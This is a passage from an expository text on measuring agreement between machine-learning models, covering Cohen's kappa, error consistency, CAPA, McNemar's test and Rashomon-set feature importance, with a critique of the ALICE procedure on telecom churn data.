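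Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, criticize error consistency for its sensitivity to accuracy. They instead estimate how strongly each image inclines a network or a brain towards one category, and correlate these estimates across the pair being compared. By this measure, image networks were about as similar to one another as two monkeys' brains were, whereas earlier studies using error consistency had found networks much more similar to one another than people are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that equal agreement scores can correspond to very different underlying correlations when the models' answer rates differ.

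Error consistency is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which requires only the models' existing answers:

1. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeping both models' results for each case together.
2. Calculate error consistency on the drawn cases.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

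In their simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They recommend at least 1,000 cases and accuracies of around 75%, and no higher than 90%, because very accurate models make too few mistakes to compare. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image networks with humans, the gap between humans and machines remained, but each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

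With the 1,400 test customers in the churn data, the interval would narrow to a width of roughly 0.1, assuming its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The bootstrap covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of customers. It leaves out the variation from training, since a neural network trained again from a different random start would make somewhat different mistakes.

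### Different wrong answers and probabilities

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. It also ignores how confident the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to fix both problems. They designed it for language models answering multiple-choice questions:

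CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

The sum runs over a question's m options, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The sum equals the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The factor 1/(m − 1) is the chance that two independent models, both wrong, pick the same wrong option.

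Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each, putting all their probability on one option. Both are right on 40 questions and both wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on another 20. Error consistency is 0.17 however the 20 shared failures turn out, but CAPA depends on how often the wrong answers match:

| Matching wrong answers, out of 20 | Error consistency | CAPA |
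|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A churn model can be wrong about a customer in only one way, so CAPA calculated from its labels equals error consistency. Using probabilities makes a difference because CAPA then treats some conflicting and matching labels almost alike. The sum in c_obs is about 0.50 when two models give a customer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, where the labels conflict, and about 0.51 when they give 0.99 and 0.51, where the labels match.

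A drawback of using probabilities this way is that identical models can score below 1. If two copies of a churn model always gave the true outcome a probability of 0.8, c_obs and c_exp would both be 0.68 and CAPA would be 0. An analyst who wants to know whether two models give similar probabilities should also look at the average difference between those probabilities.

CAPA adjusts for accuracy but still counts shared right answers as agreement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure only how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. They also correct for wrong options that attract many models. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the rank correlation between their corrected measure and CAPA was 0.87 to 0.98, so the choice of measure seldom changes which pairs of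 models look most alike.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

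*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for whether the models shared a developer.

More recent models fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For five weaker open models, which averaged 66% accuracy, it was 0.20. For two equally accurate models, this correlation is the same number as error consistency. Hossain and colleagues convert it into an effective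 number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three strong judges are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, so their unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the pattern. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions and a model is marked wrong on 8%, more than a third of the model's recorded errors may come from the key, and other accurate models would share those errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few false ones had little effect.

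*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Across 62 tasks, the deviation scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The study correlated the size of the deviations rather than counting matching wrong answers, so it does not directly contradict Goel and colleagues, but the trend may not hold for every task.

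Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the multiple-choice versions was 41% and Llama's was 51%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. Training two churn models on the same customer records may likewise make them right and wrong about the same customers, which an analyst can check by calculating their error consistency.

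### Agreement between numerical predictions

Kappa does not suit models that predict numbers, such as house prices, because two such predictions are almost never identical. For these models, Anasashvili and Jeleskovic use the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' predictions for case i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset between the models, and the denominator removes any difference in scale. The correlation can therefore be perfect when the predictions are far apart, as in this example with prices in thousands of dollars:

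| Model | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | Pearson correlation with A | Concordance with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (always 50 higher) | 250 | 350 | 450 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| C (always half) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A buyer would not say that A and C agree. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their own comparison because earlier work had shown it to be unsuitable as a measure of agreement. The last column of the table gives the concordance correlation coefficient, a standard alternative that penalizes differences in level and scale:

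concordance = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of predictions and s_x² and s_y² are their variances, all calculated by dividing by the number of cases. The average absolute difference is easier to explain, since it is in dollars.

A few extreme cases can also dominate the Pearson correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors on rough numerical estimates, but only 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. One of these methods is the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of values. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses both correlations to compare how seven language models score the same texts, since models can rank texts similarly even if their scores aren't linearly related.

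Shared skill inflates correlations just as it inflates kappa. Suppose two models each predict the true price plus an independent error, and the variance of the true prices is four times that of the errors. The predictions then have a correlation of 0.8, even though the errors are independent. Kim and colleagues avoided this when language models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, by subtracting a human rating from each model's rating and correlating the differences.

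### McNemar's test

McNemar's test examines whether two models differ in accuracy on the same cases. It uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If b is the number that only model A got right and c is the number that only model B got right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models are equally accurate in general, b and c should differ only by chance, and a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test gives the probability of such an uneven split if a fair coin decided each case. ALICE offers both tests and applies them to versions of the same model with different features removed.

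The test does not measure agreement. Two hypothetical comparisons on 1,400 test customers show how far apart the results can be:

| Only A right | Only B right | Same label | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 57% | No sign of a difference (χ² = 0) |
| 0 | 10 | 99% | Significant difference (exact p = 0.002) |

In the first comparison, switching models would change the labels of 600 customers, but the test detects no difference because the gains and losses cancel out. In the second, the models almost always agree, but B is right whenever they disagree.

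A small test set can miss a real difference in accuracy, so a non-significant result does not prove that two models are equally accurate. The test treats the fitted models as fixed, so it cannot show whether one type of model would still do better after retraining. If an analyst enters the predicted labels instead of whether each prediction was correct, the test checks whether both models predict leaving equally often.

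### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers would get a different label from the other model? | Percentage agreement | No |
| Do the models pick out the same customers more than their answer rates would produce? | Cohen's kappa on labels | No |
| Do they fail on the same cases more than their accuracies would produce? | Error consistency | Yes |
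| Do they choose the same wrong options, taking probabilities into account? | CAPA | Yes |
| Do numerical predictions rise and fall together? | Pearson correlation | No |
| Are numerical predictions close to each other? | Concordance or average absolute difference | No |
| Do numerical predictions miss in the same direction? | Correlation of errors | Yes |
| Is one model more accurate than the other? | McNemar's test | Yes |

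The telephone company does not yet know which of its current customers will leave, so for these customers it can calculate only the measures that don't require true outcomes. It has to estimate error consistency from past customers and assume that the models' mistakes still overlap to the same degree.

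## Combining feature elimination with agreement: the ALICE procedure

ALICE (Automated Learning for Insightful Comparison and Evaluation) runs backward elimination on two models side by side and calculates Cohen's kappa between their predictions in every round. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic designed it for analysts who have trained two models for the same task, typically a black box and a simpler one.

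### Why compare models instead of explaining one?

Free software libraries and chatbots that write code now let people with little training build a neural network. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic doubt that these people gain much from explanation methods that are complicated or tied to one type of model. Most analysts already train several models and keep the one with the best score, so they have what they need to calculate how far the models agree, which the scores don't measure.

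Anasashvili and Jeleskovic also hope to learn about the black box itself. People can interpret a logistic regression's coefficients, so a network that labels customers the same way should be easier to understand. The idea comes from methods such as LIME, but ALICE's regression is not a surrogate fitted to the network, so either model may be wrong when they disagree.

The argument from convenience is stronger, since kappa takes almost no time to compute. The hope of insight into the network is harder to justify, because two models can reach the same labels in different ways.

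### The procedure

ALICE needs two models, a training set, a held-out set and a performance measure, which is F1 in the churn experiment:

1. Train both models on all the features, predict the held-out cases, and record each model's score and the kappa between them.
2. For each model separately, leave out each remaining feature in turn, retrain, and record the new predictions and score.
3. Rank each model's new sets of predictions from best to worst.
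4. Calculate kappa between the two models' best sets, then between their second-best sets, and so on down to the worst. Report the kappa for the best pair, and the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.
5. Permanently remove from each model the feature whose absence gave that model its best score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each model has one feature left.

Step 4 pairs the models by rank rather than by the feature left out, and step 5 can remove a different feature from each model. In the first round of removals, the network scored best without internet service and the regression scored best without longitude, so ALICE compared a network that used the longitude of the customer's home with a regression that did not. The two models also had different inputs in every later round.

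Users can exempt chosen features from removal. They can also group the yes-or-no columns that come from one categorical feature, such as payment method, so that the procedure removes them together. A second function collects each model's best predictions from every round, ranks them, and applies McNemar's test to adjacent pairs in the ranking.

### Agreement with all the features

Anasashvili and Jeleskovic ran ALICE on the 7,032 churn records three times, once for each pair of models. Because customers who leave are a minority, the researchers balanced the training data with SMOTE, which creates artificial leavers by interpolating between similar real ones. They did not rebalance the test set of about 1,400 customers. They used an automated search to choose the network's layers and their sizes, and a threshold of 0.5 for all three models.

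With all 22 features, the kappas were as follows:

| Pair | Kappa | Label on the Landis and Koch scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network and logistic regression | 0.846 | Almost perfect |
| Neural network and random forest | 0.796 | Substantial |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.791 | Substantial |

The labels exaggerate the contrast, since 0.796 is less than 0.01 below the top category. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic suggest that the network and the regression agree more because both apply the same S-shaped function as their last step and both are trained with gradient-based methods. They add that it is hard to go beyond speculation.

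Another possible reason is that the forest flags a different number of customers. Two models can both have an F1 of 0.64 while one flags 385 of the 1,400 customers and the other flags 600. Even if the second flags everyone the first does, the kappa between them is only 0.67. The published results give F1 and kappa but not the number of customers flagged, so they cannot rule this out.

### How much agreement should we expect?

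A kappa of 0.846 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose that 27% of customers leave, roughly the share in the Telco data. Two models each catch 75% of the leavers (a recall of 0.75) and wrongly flag 25% of the stayers (a false-positive rate of 0.25). Their F1 is then 0.62, close to the real scores. Suppose also that they err independently, so that among leavers, and among stayers, one model's mistakes carry no information about the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

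pₒ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Each model flags 0.27 × 0.75 + 0.73 × 0.25 = 38.5% of customers, so chance agreement is

pₑ = 0.385² + 0.615² = 0.526

and kappa is (0.625 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.21. Skill at this level, without any shared mistakes beyond chance, would therefore produce a kappa of only about 0.21. If the real network and regression have roughly these error rates, the observed kappa implies a very different pattern among the 1,400 test customers:

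| | Independent errors | Kappa of 0.846 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with conflicting labels | 525 | 102 |
| Mistakes in common, out of 350 for each model | 88 | 299 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.81 |

The network and the regression thus make mostly the same mistakes. They may have learned similar rules, but some customers would mislead any good model. A customer who joined last month on a monthly contract looks likely to leave, and if she stays for years, every model that has learned the usual pattern will be wrong about her. Two models that both found the best possible rule for these features would agree on everyone and share every mistake, even if they computed the rule differently. We should therefore expect competent models trained on the same records to score far above 0.21.

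Replacing the network with the regression would change the labels of about 7% of the telephone company's customers. The regression also has a slightly higher F1, so the company has little reason to use the network on these data, regardless of how the network works internally.

A second copy of the network, trained on the same data from a different random start, would be a stricter baseline. If the two copies agreed with a kappa of 0.85, the regression would resemble the network as closely as another copy does, whereas a kappa of 0.95 would mean that the network differs from the regression in some consistent way. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic ran the network in two experiments but did not report how closely the two runs agreed.

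This omission matters because the suggested reason for the agreement concerns networks and regressions in general. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing predictors (particular fitted models) from comparing the learning algorithms that produce them. The kappa of 0.846 measures agreement between two predictors. A claim about learning algorithms would also have to account for variation between random starts and between training sets.

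### Agreement as features disappear

Agreement between the network and the regression first rose a little as ALICE removed features, and then fell:

| Features in each model | Features in common | Kappa | Network F1 | Regression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 0.846 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.879 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.811 | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.810 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.761 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
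| 6 | 3 | 0.676 | 0.624 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.453 | 0.548 | 0.582 |

With four features each, both models predicted about as well as they had with 22, but kappa was only 0.577. If each model still flagged 38.5% of customers, they would label about 280 of the 1,400 differently. A company that looked only at F1 would think the choice of model hardly mattered, although it would determine whether the company called each of those 280 people.

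Anasashvili and Jeleskovic conclude that the two models agree almost perfectly given enough features, and that agreement falls once each has fewer than nine. But the models were also losing the features they had in common. These were the last four in each:

| Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Months with the company | Months with the company |
| Monthly charge | Total charges |
| Lives with dependents | Contract type |
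| Technical support | Payment method |

The low kappa could mean that a network and a regression behave differently when they have little information. It could also mean that any two models would disagree if only one had contract type and payment method as inputs. ALICE changes the model type and the inputs together, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

The inputs seem to matter a great deal. The fall in agreement below nine features came in the round when contract type was removed from the network, though it stayed in the regression to the end. In the network's other experiment, with the random forest, contract type stayed in the network until only four features were left. When it was removed, kappa fell from 0.665 to 0.440, the largest drop in that experiment.

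The three pairs with four features show the same pattern:

| Pair | Kappa with all 22 features | Kappa with four features | Features in common, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and regression | 0.846 | 0.577 | 1 |
| Regression and forest | 0.791 | 0.610 | 2 |
| Network and forest | 0.796 | 0.665 | 3 |

The pair that agreed most when the inputs were identical agreed least here, and kappa rises with the number of shared features. Three pairs on one dataset are not much evidence, and the number of shared features is a crude measure, because total charges contain little information beyond the monthly charge and the number of months. Still, we would expect this order if the inputs were causing the disagreement.

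One of the two pairs in the final round consisted of a network that used only the monthly charge and a regression that used only total charges. The published mean implies a kappa of about −0.17 for this pair, which is below chance. This is probably because customers with high monthly bills tend to leave, while high total charges suggest that a customer has stayed for years.

### Is there a trade-off between performance and agreement?

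Anasashvili and Jeleskovic propose that analysts use these results to weigh performance against interpretability, choosing between the features with which the network predicts best and those with which it agrees best with the regression. In the first experiment, the network's F1 peaked at 0.644 with 11 features, where kappa was 0.811. Kappa peaked at 0.879 with 16 features, where the network's F1 was 0.639.

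The 0.005 loss in F1 is smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 0.02 for a score near 0.63 on a test set of this size, so neither set of features is reliably better. The higher kappa also does not make the network readable. An analyst who wants a readable model can use the regression, whose F1 with its own 16 features was 0.637.

The trade-off could be real on a dataset where the network predicts much better than the regression. High agreement would then be a drawback, because the network can improve on the regression only by labeling some customers differently.

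### Luck in the choice of features

ALICE uses the same customers to choose the features, score the models and measure agreement. This can produce selection bias, and the churn results show signs of it. With all the features, the regression had the highest F1, followed by the network and the forest. The order was reversed for the best F1 scores reached during elimination, which were 0.652 for the forest, 0.644 for the network and 0.640 for the regression.

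The first removal raised the network's F1 by about 0.02 in both of its experiments. The removed feature was internet service in one and gender in the other. Chance is a simpler explanation for these gains than both features harming the network, though that is also possible. A network's results vary slightly between training runs, and ALICE trained it 22 times in that round and kept the run that did best on the test customers. The regression's results don't vary in this way, and its first removal changed its F1 by only 0.001.

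The network's later removals also differed between the two experiments, as expected when small score differences decide them. An analyst who saw only the first run might conclude that the network could do without contract type. In the second run, however, a network with only the number of months, the monthly charge, dependents and contract type had an F1 of 0.643, and no network in that run scored higher.

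Anasashvili and Jeleskovic contrast this with the regression, which they call robust because it dropped the same features in the same order in both of its experiments. But ALICE chooses which features to remove from each model without regard to the other model, so the second experiment repeated the same calculation on the same records. Testing robustness would require a different sample of customers.

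### What the error bands measure

The published graphs show a band around each round's mean kappa, based on the standard deviation over all pairs in that round. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic treat these bands as confidence intervals and take them as confirmation that the network's higher agreement with the regression is "not at random".

The bands show how much kappa varies among the pairs within a round, which differ in which feature each model lacks but use the same test customers. A wide band means that agreement depends heavily on the missing feature. The standard deviation grows from 0.026 in the first round of removals to 0.309 in the last, where the only two kappas are 0.453 and −0.17. The bands do not show how much kappa would change if the models were tested on another 1,400 customers.

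A standard approximation can fill part of this gap. For models that flag 38.5% of 1,400 customers, it gives a 95% interval for agreement of about 0.82 to 0.87 between the network and the regression, and 0.76 to 0.83 between the network and the forest. The intervals barely overlap, so the difference between the pairs is probably not due only to which customers were in the test set, though it could still be due to chance in how the one network and one forest were trained.

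### A test statistic that does not fit

The McNemar results are much harder to accept. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic compared each model's best predictions with its second-best, its second-best with its third-best, and so on. Every difference was significant, with p-values of zero to six decimal places. The largest statistic, 283.1, was for the two best logistic regressions, which both had an F1 of 0.640. One used 11 features, and the other used the same features except paperless billing and the company's estimate of the customer's lifetime value.

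The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b counts the customers that only the first regression got right and c counts those that only the second got right. The gap between b and c cannot exceed their sum, so the statistic cannot exceed the gap. A value of 283.1 therefore requires one regression to be right about at least 284 more customers than the other. On a test set of 1,400, the two regressions would have to label at least a fifth of the customers differently, and their accuracies would differ by at least 20 percentage points.

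Two models with an F1 of 0.640 cannot differ by 284 mistakes on these data. If 27% of the 1,400 customers leave, there are 378 leavers. For a given F1, a model makes the most mistakes if it catches every leaver but raises many false alarms, and the fewest if it raises no false alarms. At an F1 of 0.640, these extremes are about 425 and 200 mistakes, a difference of 225. For a difference of 284, at least a third of the test customers would have to be leavers.

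ALICE runs McNemar's test with a function from the Python library statsmodels that can apply a continuity correction. The correction, which Williams also includes in the formula, subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, so the required gap would be slightly larger still. Applying the test to the predicted labels instead of to right and wrong answers would avoid the contradiction. But one regression would then have to flag at least 284 more customers than the other, which is hard to believe when they differ by two minor features.

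The published statistic and F1 scores therefore cannot both be right if the test compared correct and incorrect predictions on the test set, but the arithmetic does not show where the error is. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic have published their code, train-test split and saved results. A logistic regression trains quickly, so anyone can refit the two models and count the changed labels. Until someone does, the McNemar results are not evidence that removing a feature significantly changes a model's predictions.

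### Caveats and plans

Anasashvili and Jeleskovic present the churn results as initial experiments. They did not try to maximize the models' performance, and they concede that the success of the McNemar comparison is not obvious at first glance. ALICE can also compare models that predict numbers, but they had not tested this. In notes accompanying the code, they warn that randomness in training networks and forests may prevent exact reproduction of the results.

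Two of their planned extensions would address weaknesses in the design. The first is to add meaningless artificial features and check whether both models discard them. The correct result would be known in advance, which it is not for the churn data. The second is to use the coefficients of a logistic or linear regression to choose which features to remove from the network. The two models would then have the same inputs in every round, so a fall in agreement could no longer come from different features. However, this method might remove features that only a network can use, such as the two coins whose difference determines the outcome.

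Planned extensions to ALICE also include forward selection, other measures of agreement, and more types of model. These would make the procedure more flexible but would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of its inputs.

### A repaired design

Such problems are common. Of five papers that Williams reviewed for a recent leading conference, only one compared models satisfactorily. A better version of the ALICE experiment could keep backward elimination and kappa and change what surrounds them:

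1. **Separate the customers into three groups.** Use one to train the models, one to choose the features, and one only for the final scores and kappas.
2. **Train both types of model on both sets of features.** With four features, for example, train a network and a regression on the network's four, and another network and regression on the regression's four.
3. **Retrain the network and the forest from several random starts**, and calculate kappa between copies that have the same features.
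4. **Report more than kappa.** Give each model's accuracy and the number of customers it flags, along with their error consistency. Repeat the comparison with thresholds that make both models flag equally many customers.
5. **Measure the uncertainty.** Resample the final test customers to get an interval for each kappa and for the difference between two kappas, and repeat the whole procedure with new training samples.
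6. **Use several datasets**, including artificial ones with a known rule and some useless features.

The second and third steps would show why agreement falls. These invented kappas for models with four features illustrate two possible results:

| Comparison | If inputs cause the fall | If model type causes the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Network and regression, same features | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two regressions, different features | 0.60 | 0.80 |
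| Two copies of the network, same features | 0.82 | 0.85 |

In the first case, the regression resembles the network almost as closely as another copy of the network does, and giving two regressions different features is enough to produce the disagreement. In the second, the choice of features matters less, and the network differs from the regression even when both use the same features. Real results would probably fall between the two.

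The crossed comparison, which trains each model on the other's features, adds only two fits per round to the 506 needed to eliminate features from two models. Retraining takes more computation, but an analyst could do it at a few points, such as when 22, 11 and four features remain.

For the fifth step, the bootstrap that Klein and colleagues recommend for error consistency also works for kappa. When they reanalysed a result averaged over several conditions, they repeated the entire calculation on each resample, including the averaging. An ALICE analysis should likewise recalculate both kappas on the same resampled customers before subtracting one from the other, because an unusually difficult group of customers may affect both. Repeating the procedure on new training samples from one company's records gives results that are not independent, because the samples overlap. Williams points to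 a version of the t-test that allows for this correlation.

Williams would also replace the significance tests between feature sets with an estimate of whether the difference is large enough to matter. The analyst decides in advance what difference she would ignore, such as anything under one percentage point of accuracy, and then estimates the probability that the true difference is smaller than that margin. If that probability is at least 95%, she treats the two models as practically equivalent. If there is at least a 95% probability that one model is better by more than the margin, she prefers that model. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. For the regressions with 11 and nine features, this would show whether the company can stop recording paperless billing and lifetime value without losing accuracy it cares about, which a p-value of zero does not show.

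## What equally accurate models show about a feature's importance

In the ALICE experiments, a network and a regression, each using four features, predicted about equally well but shared only one feature. Someone who studied only the network would have thought that the monthly charge mattered and contract type did not, and someone who studied only the regression, the reverse. To avoid this problem, several researchers have proposed measuring a feature's importance across all the good models instead of in one.

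### The Rashomon set

In 2001, Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : average loss of f ≤ average loss of f_ref + ε }

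Here F is the class of models, such as all logistic regressions on the 22 churn features. The reference model is f_ref, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. If the reference model mislabels 20% of customers and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that mislabels at most 21%. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging injuries, or a model trained on a separate part of the data.

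### The range of reliance among good models

Fisher and colleagues then calculate how much the good models rely on a feature. They use model reliance, the ratio by which a model's loss grows when the analyst scrambles the feature. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest value of this ratio in the Rashomon set:

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

A ratio of 1 means no reliance. (Some researchers subtract the losses instead of dividing them, in which case no reliance is 0.) These invented ranges for three churn features illustrate how to read the result:

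| Range | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.03 | No good model relies much on the feature, so the company can drop it at little cost |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Some good models ignore the feature and others rely on it heavily |
| 1.8 to 2.0 | Every good model relies heavily on the feature |

A wide range often means that features overlap. In the earlier example of a duplicated monthly charge, logistic regressions can divide the same weight between columns A and B in any proportion and predict equally well. Reliance on A runs from 1.0, when B has all the weight, to 1.5, when A has it all. If the analyst scrambles both columns together, keeping each pair of values intact, every regression has a reliance of 1.5 on the pair, because all of them use the monthly charge to the same extent, whichever column it comes from.

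If a model retrained without a feature is still good, it belongs to the Rashomon set and ignores the feature, so the low end of the range is no higher than 1. Backward elimination therefore helps to show which features a good model can do without, but not how heavily another good model might use them.

Finding the ends of the range requires searching a set that may contain infinitely many models. Fisher and colleagues developed procedures for linear and kernel regression but left neural networks as an open problem. In their simulations, intervals based on model class reliance were usually two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals from a linear model. When the real relationship was moderately curved, the wider intervals still covered the true reliance, while the ordinary ones began to miss it. With stronger curvature, both missed it because no linear model was close enough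 to the real relationship.

### What COMPAS could be using

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, which they could not run themselves. They trained models to predict its violent recidivism score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. They classed age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" features, and race and sex as "inadmissible".

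They used 500 defendants to fix the model class, the reference model and the margin, which was 10% of the cross-validated loss. They measured reliance on the other 2,873. The models were kernel regressions, which predict a defendant's score from those of similar defendants. These were the results when the researchers scrambled each group of features together:

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | 95% bootstrap interval |
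|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raised the squared error of a good model by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three features raised it by at least 77%. Models retrained without race and sex had 0.94 times the error of models trained with them, so they predicted slightly better. That result alone could not rule out another good model that relied heavily on race and sex, but the 56% maximum limits how heavily any good model in the class could rely on them.

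These ranges describe models that imitate COMPAS. To apply them to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or their unrecorded proxies. They make the same assumption about the admissible features. Under these assumptions, they conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS, and a smaller one than the admissible features. Outsiders cannot check the assumptions without access to COMPAS.

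The conclusion also does not show that COMPAS is fair to Black defendants. The range covers race and sex together, with no separate figure for race. Prior offences can act as a proxy for race where the police arrest one racial group disproportionately, and Fisher and colleagues count any such influence as admissible. They acknowledge that the boundary between admissible and inadmissible features is often unclear.

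### Why test accuracy does not choose among the models

Choosing the model with the best test score often doesn't solve this problem, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explained in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the analyst gets.

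In the LIME experiment's photographs of huskies and wolves, only the wolves stood in snow. A classifier that detects snow and one that recognizes the animals would therefore both score perfectly on any number of photographs chosen the same way. Telling the two classifiers apart requires photographs of huskies in snow or wolves on grass.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which the most accurate model on the data is the wrong one. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information missing from the rest of the image, so the most accurate model on those data has to use it. Any two models trained well on those images should therefore both rely on the ink. In an underspecified problem, two training runs that differ only in random seed can produce models with different faults.

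The researchers found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained models with changes that didn't affect ordinary test performance, then gave them "stress tests". Some compare performance between groups of people, and others use data from a different source, such as another camera. Contrastive tests change one aspect of an input to check whether the output changes as it should. Similarly, to learn whether a churn model uses contract type sensibly, an analyst needs cases where contract type varies separately from the features that usually accompany it.

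### From a range to a distribution

Both ends of the model class reliance range can depend heavily on which cases are in the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied across samples from ten to more than ten thousand. For one feature, the range of importance, measured as a difference in loss, was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that a good model doesn't have to use the feature, and from the second that every good model does.

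Their alternative, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), combines the results from many samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Find every model in the Rashomon set for that sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. Repeat this many times, and average the resulting distributions so that each sample counts equally.

In symbols, for feature j and any value k,

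RID_j(k) = average over samples of (number of good models in which j's importance is at most k / number of good models)

Suppose one sample of churn records has ten good trees, two of which get no benefit from contract type, and another has 1,000 good trees, 600 of which get none. The shares are 0.2 and 0.6, and RID(0) is their average, 0.4, so contract type has a 60% probability of positive importance. The analyst can also calculate an average or an interval for its importance from the same distribution.

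Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four artificial problems with known rules. RID and four other methods separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly. In a harder test, the researchers calculated intervals from one dataset and checked whether those intervals contained each feature's importance to the true rule in 500 new datasets. RID's intervals did so 95% of the time, while every competing method almost always missed at least one feature.

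RID describes the process behind the data only under the additional assumption that models with losses similar to the true rule's also give features similar importance to the true rule. Duplicated columns would violate this assumption. If columns A and B are identical and the true rule uses only A, a model that uses B in place of A has exactly the same loss but gives A no importance.

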